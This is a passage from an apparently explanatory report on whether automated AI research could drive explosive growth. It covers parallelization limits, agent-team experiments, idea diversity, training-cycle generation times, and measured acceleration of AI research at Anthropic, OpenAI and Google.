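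Growth could accelerate slowly when tasks complement each other. In a model of this by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth eventually accelerates, but output is only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40, according to Agrawal and colleagues.

### Research or everything else?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* questions the emphasis on research. American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and Epoch AI adds about the same for public research, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment and buildings explains around half, and much of the rest comes from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

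Epoch AI concludes that AI will add more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and a company that invents something usually captures only part of the benefit. Epoch AI accepts that fully automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. It expects broad automation to add more, perhaps making the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today.

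Epoch AI also expects AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, because research involves much more than reasoning. An official survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and Epoch AI judged that only six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, need reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was in this group. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

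The 2026 results in mathematics are a partial counterexample, since AI helped solve well-known problems without being able to do any physical work. Epoch AI's classification is also too strict, because it treats tasks such as planning a study as beyond a system that can only reason. AI agents may be able to do many of those tasks without a body. The argument remains strong for physical tasks, which would limit progress in medicine.

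Epoch AI's objection to the growth statistics is less damaging to the case for explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues take their returns to research from Bloom and colleagues, who attribute all TFP growth to research. Epoch AI calls that assumption unsupported and attributes only half of TFP growth to research. Halving r for general technology in the simplified calculation raises the threshold from 13.3 to 13.8 percent, because so much of the feedback comes through hardware.

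The threshold is far more sensitive to how much hardware research AI can do. If AI did none of it, the remaining links would add up to only 2.5f. AI would then have to do 40 percent of the work in every other sector before growth could become explosive, even without bottlenecks between tasks.

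## How many researchers can work at once, and how short a research cycle can be

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from a contrast between research and manufacturing. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a laboratory that does everything twice only produces a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing.

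Besides avoiding duplicate work, researchers have to keep track of each other's results, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. Some steps also can't start until others are finished. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a network of these dependencies. Suppose a project has 100 one-day steps, and its longest chain of dependent steps has 20. One researcher needs 100 days. Five researchers need at least 20 days, and adding more researchers doesn't lower that minimum.

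The basic model allows for all this with λ. But if λ is constant, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however crowded the field already is, which leads to absurd results. Trammell gives the example of a team of engineers who would normally double a robot factory's productivity in seven years, or about 370,000 periods of ten minutes. If λ is 1, the model implies that 370,000 times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. If λ is 0.5, about 140 billion times as many could. In a real factory, somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. No number of engineers with today's tools could do that in a few hours, let alone ten minutes.

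### Parallelization technology

Trammell therefore adds another input to the model, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes in it at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. If P is the largest number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy, then:

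effective research effort = the smaller of L and P

This could greatly reduce the effect of a sudden jump in the number of researchers. In the earlier example with a λ of 3/4, going from 10,000 people to 20 million AI researchers made research 300 times as fast. If P were one million, the other 19 million would add nothing, and research would be only 32 times as fast.

P can rise as technology improves. The effect on the software feedback loop depends on how fast it rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard model still holds. If P grows more slowly than the number of researchers but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

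These cases fit into the law of motion. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, P is already the tighter limit, and each 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises P by φ (phi) percent. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(φλ−β), so progress accelerates only if φ is above β/λ, which is 1/r. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, the results are:

| φ | Change in the pace of progress with each doubling of software |
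|---|---|
| 1 | +15% |
| 0.85 | +7% |
| 0.71 | none |
| 0.5 | −10% |

The pace becomes ten times as fast after 17 doublings if φ is 1, and after 35 if φ is 0.85. Software may have fewer than 35 doublings left, since the estimate was 20 to 53.

Historical estimates of r contain little information about φ. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data rarely include cases where P runs out. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the loop will not explode in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on φ.

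AI researchers would start with an advantage because new copies can begin with the same knowledge and project notes, and can share code and experiment logs without months of onboarding. Trammell expects this to raise P a great deal, but only once. Raising it further would require continually inventing better ways to coordinate, which is a research problem with its own diminishing returns. Trammell still thinks automated R&D will probably cause a technological explosion, and objects mainly to forecasts of its timing that leave P out.

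Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise the limit. Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the improvements people have made to NanoGPT. People could have found them all at once if each works without the others, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

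### Experiments with up to 100 agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. AI agents worked on 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for AI chips, writing formal proofs and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program could score every attempt. Most of the results come from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

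When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, extra agents soon stopped helping much. The first 20 brought 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is on average about:

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The formula is approximate and gives slightly high values. Calculated exactly, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million is 4.9 above and the best of a billion is 6.1 above.

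Agents that shared notes on a forum did better than agents working separately. On a task about classifying points in a network, the average team of ten scored 79 out of 100, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64. Agents copied each other, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, but it leads a large one to settle on a single approach.

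100 agents usually did best when split into separate teams of ten. Those teams beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the two were compared, and beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On the hardest proof, they raised the best score from 19 to 55. Teams did worse with a manager on the tasks tested, because the other agents had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

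So the same agents can achieve quite different amounts depending on how they are organised, which supports Trammell's idea that P depends on tools and methods. The decline beyond 64 agents is less certain, because Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times. The forum index in the largest teams also listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented the decline. The method needs a reliable way to score results, which many research questions lack.

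The study does not give a value for λ, and one task shows that λ is hard to measure because the estimate depends on β. The average agent made a program 3.58 times as fast, and the average team of ten made it 6.74 times as fast. These results would imply a λ of about 0.17 if further percentage gains got no harder (β = 0), 0.35 if β were 1, and 0.58 if β were 2. An experiment has to vary both the number of agents and the length of the work to separate the effect of crowding from that of rising difficulty.

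Wang and colleagues did vary the run length on the network task. Giving one agent 12 hours instead of six raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Two agents sharing notes for six hours, which uses the same number of agent-hours, gained 5.4 points, so at this scale adding a second agent helped more than doubling the time.

### More speed or more intelligence?

In *Swarm Scaling*, a post summarised in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord estimates λ for swarms, or large teams of AI agents. A swarm of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to get the same result. Each agent therefore used about half as many, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time, which implies a λ of 0.5. More generally, having ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ord had hoped for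 a lower value, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mainly means many problems get solved sooner, and that the gains shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up the work.

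Ord and Naam can both be right, because they measure different things. Ord compares a swarm with one agent that works for longer, while Naam measures how much harder a problem the swarm can solve. If one agent gets little further by working five times as long, a swarm that matches it gets little further too. In the basic model, Ord's measure is close to λ, and Naam's combines λ with the rising difficulty that β describes.

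The formula for the best of N attempts supports Naam, since going from 100 agents to a billion improves the expected best result by less than four standard deviations. But a company would not have a billion researchers attempt one problem separately when they could work on many problems and build on each other's results. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, notes that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents. This shows that swarms can contribute to very hard problems, though a single agent with more time might also have succeeded. Naam agrees that the data are thin and that better coordination could change the conclusion.

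How many agents can usefully work at once depends largely on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports large gains from adding agents when they can work in parallel, but small gains or even losses when each step depends on the last. In an Anthropic experiment, agents searching for security flaws could choose where to look, and they built their own tools and began to specialise. A flaw that one agent missed did not spoil another's work. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents relied on each other, as in large software projects. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks can be divided up, since the agents can share information occasionally. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can test many small changes to a training program in parallel, but they must wait for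 a large model to be trained before they can study it.

### Do copies count as different researchers?

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may have the same ideas and blind spots. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of current systems. Even a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Shared blind spots matter most when researchers pool their judgement. Suppose N copies rate how promising an experiment is, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho). Their average rating is then as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N−1)ρ) independent judges. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred copies are as reliable as about nine independent judges, and a million copies are as reliable as ten.

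Every copy of an automated researcher is as able as the first, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones. The copies could also read different papers and work on different problems, and so learn different things. The case for using many copies is strong where the work consists of many separate tasks. It is weaker for choosing research directions, because thousands of copies with the same taste could all overlook the same idea.

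Current AI systems propose a narrower range of ideas than people do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five systems for producing ideas. Each attempt started from five published papers. Tang and Yang represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The AI ideas were 7.5 percent closer together than human papers, and closer to their starting papers than later human work was.

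Using several models made the ideas only a little more varied. The average distance between ideas was 0.554 for the AI ideas overall, 0.570 between different models and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range, 11 percent below the human papers. The other four models were small open models. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics.

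A gap of 7.5 percent is smaller than one might expect from clones. But an average distance does not show how soon a million copies would start to repeat each other, so it does not give a value for λ. Part of the gap may come from writing style, since a model tends to describe different ideas in similar words.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes this narrowness more specifically. It found that language models repeatedly pick a prominent technical concept and combine it with something closely related. People more often make a specific change, such as replacing a fragile component or separating two mechanisms that others had confused.

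Ideas from a narrow range can still be good. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, AI-generated ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth, although they were less diverse. That may be enough for a company that needs one good product, but research that continues for years is more likely to exhaust a narrow range.

Human scientists who use the same AI tools may also converge. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which scientists who had adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who had not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. The adopters may already have been more productive, so AI did not necessarily cause the threefold difference.

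Developers can make copies differ. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents improving the training of a small language model formed separate teams for the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer (the method for adjusting the weights). Their seven improvements came from several directions. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make a group of AI systems more varied than a human team of the same size, because artificial networks are much easier to change than brains. The lack of variety may therefore be temporary, but some experiments will take time no matter how varied the researchers are.

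### Generation time

Ord studies this limit through the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. This time varies enormously with the kind of improvement. AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, while a better method for pretraining (the long main training run) takes months to produce a better model. Replacing the most advanced technique for printing chips could take decades.

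The law of motion treats every improvement as if it immediately raised the number or quality of AI researchers. Ord compares the real process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People hardly notice steps that short, but the steps are much longer when an AI system takes months to train.

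Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with an example from Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Nobody expects this to happen, if only because chip research gets harder and factories need time to produce new chips.

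Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected and take three years and nine months. The fifth finishes at the end of year four, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast as they would be without the limit. After that, their speed grows by a constant factor of 16 each year.

Ord proves a general version of this result. Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy it, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Larger improvements cannot make up for failing this condition. If there is any minimum generation time, only a finite number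 of generations fit into a year, and each can add only a finite amount.

Generation time is the length of one research round, while doubling time is how long software takes to become twice as good. If a round takes three months and makes software four times as good, the doubling time is six weeks. If the next round also takes three months but makes software 16 times as good, the doubling time falls to three weeks, while the generation time stays the same. Growth can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time, although software quality can never reach infinity.

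### What a three-month training run would change

Extra chips can shorten a three-month training run only so far, because training adjusts the weights in a long series of steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. More chips can process more examples per step, but they cannot start the next step early. Trammell notes that shortening such a chain of computations takes better technology, such as faster chips.

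The earlier estimate that progress could become ten times as fast in 17 months ignores this delay. Suppose instead that discoveries come into use only every three months, when a new model replaces the old one. With g for the initial growth rate per month, the law of motion gives:

A(next)^β = A(now)^β + 3βg × A(now)^λ

With the same λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, and a g of 13.5 percent, software efficiency rises as follows:

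| Months after full automation | Immediate feedback | New model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 | 13 times | 5.1 times |
| 18 | 1,900 times | 18 times |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 107 times |
| 30 | – | 1,900 times |

The three-month cycle delays the 1,900-fold improvement by a year and makes the acceleration harder to notice. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be 16 times as high after 18 months, almost the same as the 18 times in the table. The difference becomes clear only in the following year.

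The true delay could be longer, because a three-month run can use only the ideas that existed when it started. It could also be shorter, because a company can apply some improvements to models it is already running.

AI researchers could also shorten the runs themselves, as Forethought expects. If the first cycle took three months and each later one took 10 percent less time, infinitely many cycles would fit into 30 months. If no cycle could take less than one month, the company would reach that minimum after about 21 months and then complete 12 cycles a year. Ord expects every type of feedback loop to have such a minimum, even if AI can reduce the times substantially.

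Ord therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at the speed of automated research. Eventually progress levels off as AI approaches a limit, which might come from the chips, the type of algorithm or the available training data.

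The steady phase depends on each cycle improving AI by the same percentage. If later cycles brought larger percentage gains, as they do in the table, growth would keep accelerating even after generation times stopped falling. Steady growth might still be unsafe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace.

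### Ways round the long runs

A company can start a new training run every month without waiting for the last one to finish. If each run takes three months, the company still releases a new model every month. But the model released in March cannot contribute to the one due in April, which is already two thirds of the way through its training. Overlapping runs make releases more frequent without shortening the generation time, so the time between releases is a poor measure of generation time.

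Repeated post-training can shorten the research cycle substantially. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents took a small model that had only been through pretraining and post-trained it without human direction. The work took 104 hours and cost about $12,000. The resulting model scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, compared with 66.5 for the version released by the model's developer. On tests held back until the end, it scored 48.2, compared with 47.9. About 21 such projects could be done one after another in the time a three-month training run takes.

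That does not mean a company could get 21 rounds of self-improvement. The agents were improving another model, not themselves, and that model had only four billion parameters, so it was much quicker to train than a leading one. The agents also mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one approach. They checked the format of their training data but rarely checked whether the data were correct. Such errors could accumulate if each model helped to train the next.

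Ord objects that each short loop covers only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research. A system that keeps rewriting the software around itself may make some progress, but it will probably soon run out of improvements unless the model changes too. Post-training can do more because it changes the weights, but it still starts from what the model learned in pretraining. A company could make many quick gains between long training runs and still need the next long run for further progress. Nobody yet knows how large those gains could be, and their size largely determines whether three months is the relevant generation time.

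Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. Growth rates alone are not enough to identify the kind of explosion under way. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the acceleration could come from shorter cycles or from larger gains per cycle.

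## What AI companies have measured so far

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published figures on how AI affects their own research. Most show how much of the work AI does or how much faster staff work. Only a few show how much faster AI itself is improving, which is what we need to know to judge whether automated researchers can outpace the rising difficulty of research.

### From AI-written code to faster AI progress

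Suppose researchers spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 24 hours on everything else, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If AI takes over 80 percent of the coding and nobody needs to check its code, the same work takes the researchers 27.2 hours, so they work 1.47 times as fast.

Software research speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power for experiments. If staff and computing power have equal weights and σ is 1, the pace is multiplied by the square root of 1.47, or 1.21. AI also improves because companies use more computing power for training. If that accounts for half of all progress and software for the other half, overall AI progress becomes only 1.11 times as fast.

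Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar steps in reverse to work out how much faster researchers must be working if AI progress has doubled. The table shows what the example's assumptions imply when AI takes over more of the work, with all figures as multiples of the original pace.

| What AI takes over | Speed of staff | Software research | AI progress |
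|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of coding | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| All coding | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 80% of all work | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% of all work | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

AI could therefore go from writing none of the code to writing all of it while AI progress sped up by about 15 percent. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers would have to keep getting faster to hold the new pace.

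AI can write a growing share of the code without saving anyone time. If programmers still write 100 useful lines a day and AI adds 400 lines that nobody would have paid a programmer to write, AI writes 80 percent of the code.

### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. They also report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, a measure closer to research as a whole, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If people no longer spent any time on that 26 percent and nothing else changed, they would work about 1.35 times as fast.

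OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. The count includes failed attempts, and an hour of an agent's time may achieve less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio does not measure the share of research done by agents.

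OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers now ask colleagues for less help with technical problems, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

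OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that researchers had given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results from the company's November update. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

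In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### How much faster the staff work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

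Readers of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed one reason to agree. Suppose an engineer used to spend half their time on work other than coding, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, and AI does not speed it up. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could produce at most twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's assumptions.

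In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, but Redwood Research wanted to know the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about an earlier survey. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Cotra cites more recent, informal estimates from Anthropic staff of about twelvefold.

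METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured speed without relying on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

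Both groups used AI, so the pilot measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to a later model. The total gain over working without AI must be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. But making a program run faster is the kind of task AI does best, because the result is easy to measure. If researchers sped up 1.8-fold on all their work, as they did in the pilot, AI progress would be 17 percent faster under the table's assumptions.

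AI systems can also improve greatly at one part of research. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speedup rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Nobody suggests that AI research as a whole sped up nearly as much.

### How much faster AI improves

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the pace of progress at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR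 but gave it free use of its models.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

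Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. That reading does not fit the data once internal models are included.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

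Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence for the 1.9 figure is therefore much stronger than the public evidence for what caused it.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company was less certain and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's separate *Review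 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If AI did make progress 1.7 times as fast, that is also evidence about how much experiments limit research. If software accounts for half of all progress, software research must be running at about 2.4 times its old pace. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the old pace, so either σ is higher or AI is getting more out of each experiment. If overall progress were instead 1.3 times as fast, which METR would not find surprising, software research would be 1.6 times as fast. This is possible with a σ of 0.5 if staff work four times as fast, which is the speedup Anthropic's engineers estimated.

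OpenAI's September report warns that the overall pace of progress probably lags behind its measures of activity, partly because computing power is limited. The company saw how scarce it was after 7 August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the chips in use for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads it analysed, but researchers, who evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving to other models.

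Google DeepMind has not measured any acceleration like Anthropic's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

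A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His claim and the October finding could both be true. Because research gets harder, even steady progress takes more effort every year, and AI may now supply much of the added effort. AI could then be a major factor in Google's gains without making them any faster. The pace may also have changed after October, but an interview is weaker evidence than an index.

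In public test results, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, starting around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that a new training method can speed up progress without help from automated researchers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

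### Can AI systems replace researchers yet?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it would reach 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, in early 2028. Chan and colleagues mention similar extrapolations, in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

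The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed how METR estimates the time people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

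Success on tests does not carry over fully to daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison uses the length of task at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. Naam's ratios imply a length of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the forecasts give more than six hours for the same models.

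OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Fitting a standard success curve to its two October figures suggests that agents could complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80 percent of the time, close to Naam's number, and tasks of a little over two hours 50 percent of the time. The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes and 50 minutes. So the agents' reliability on short tasks barely improved in those seven months, while the length of task they could complete half the time grew more than 2.5-fold, doubling about every five months. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, but the results suggest that Naam's conclusion about slow growth depends heavily on the choice of 80 percent.

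Naam lists objections from critics, including that some tasks inside a company may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Impossible tasks would make an 80 percent success rate much harder to reach. If nobody could complete 15 percent of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest. But this can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's 50 percent point is also far below METR's 27 hours.

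AI does worst on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

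Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Graders' scores averaged 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

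An AI model that scores 82 percent could save an employee a good deal of time if the employee can finish and correct its work quickly. But Epoch AI still needs the employee, and an AI model biased toward its own output is poorly suited to finding the flaws in it. The model of bottlenecks between tasks would predict this.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes another experiment, which tested AI agents on whole research projects. The agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the human researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts. The agents could build the software they needed, but they did not use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

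### Two sceptical arguments

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration and argues that developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI as well, just to keep up the present pace.

At the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each extra point on the capabilities index raises research effort by about 15 percent. The loop implied above, a tenth to a fifth as strong, would raise it by only 1.5 to 3 percent per point. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that would have made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

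METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the best reply so far. Cotra infers from it that Anthropic's researchers may now work about ten times as fast, after allowing for easy improvements they have already used up. That is far above Naam's range and close to what the threshold requires over those 16 points. However, the required gain has also risen, because Anthropic's newest models score higher than Opus 4.8. Cotra also assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 times, Naam could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam criticises Anthropic for withholding the evidence that would help settle this, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

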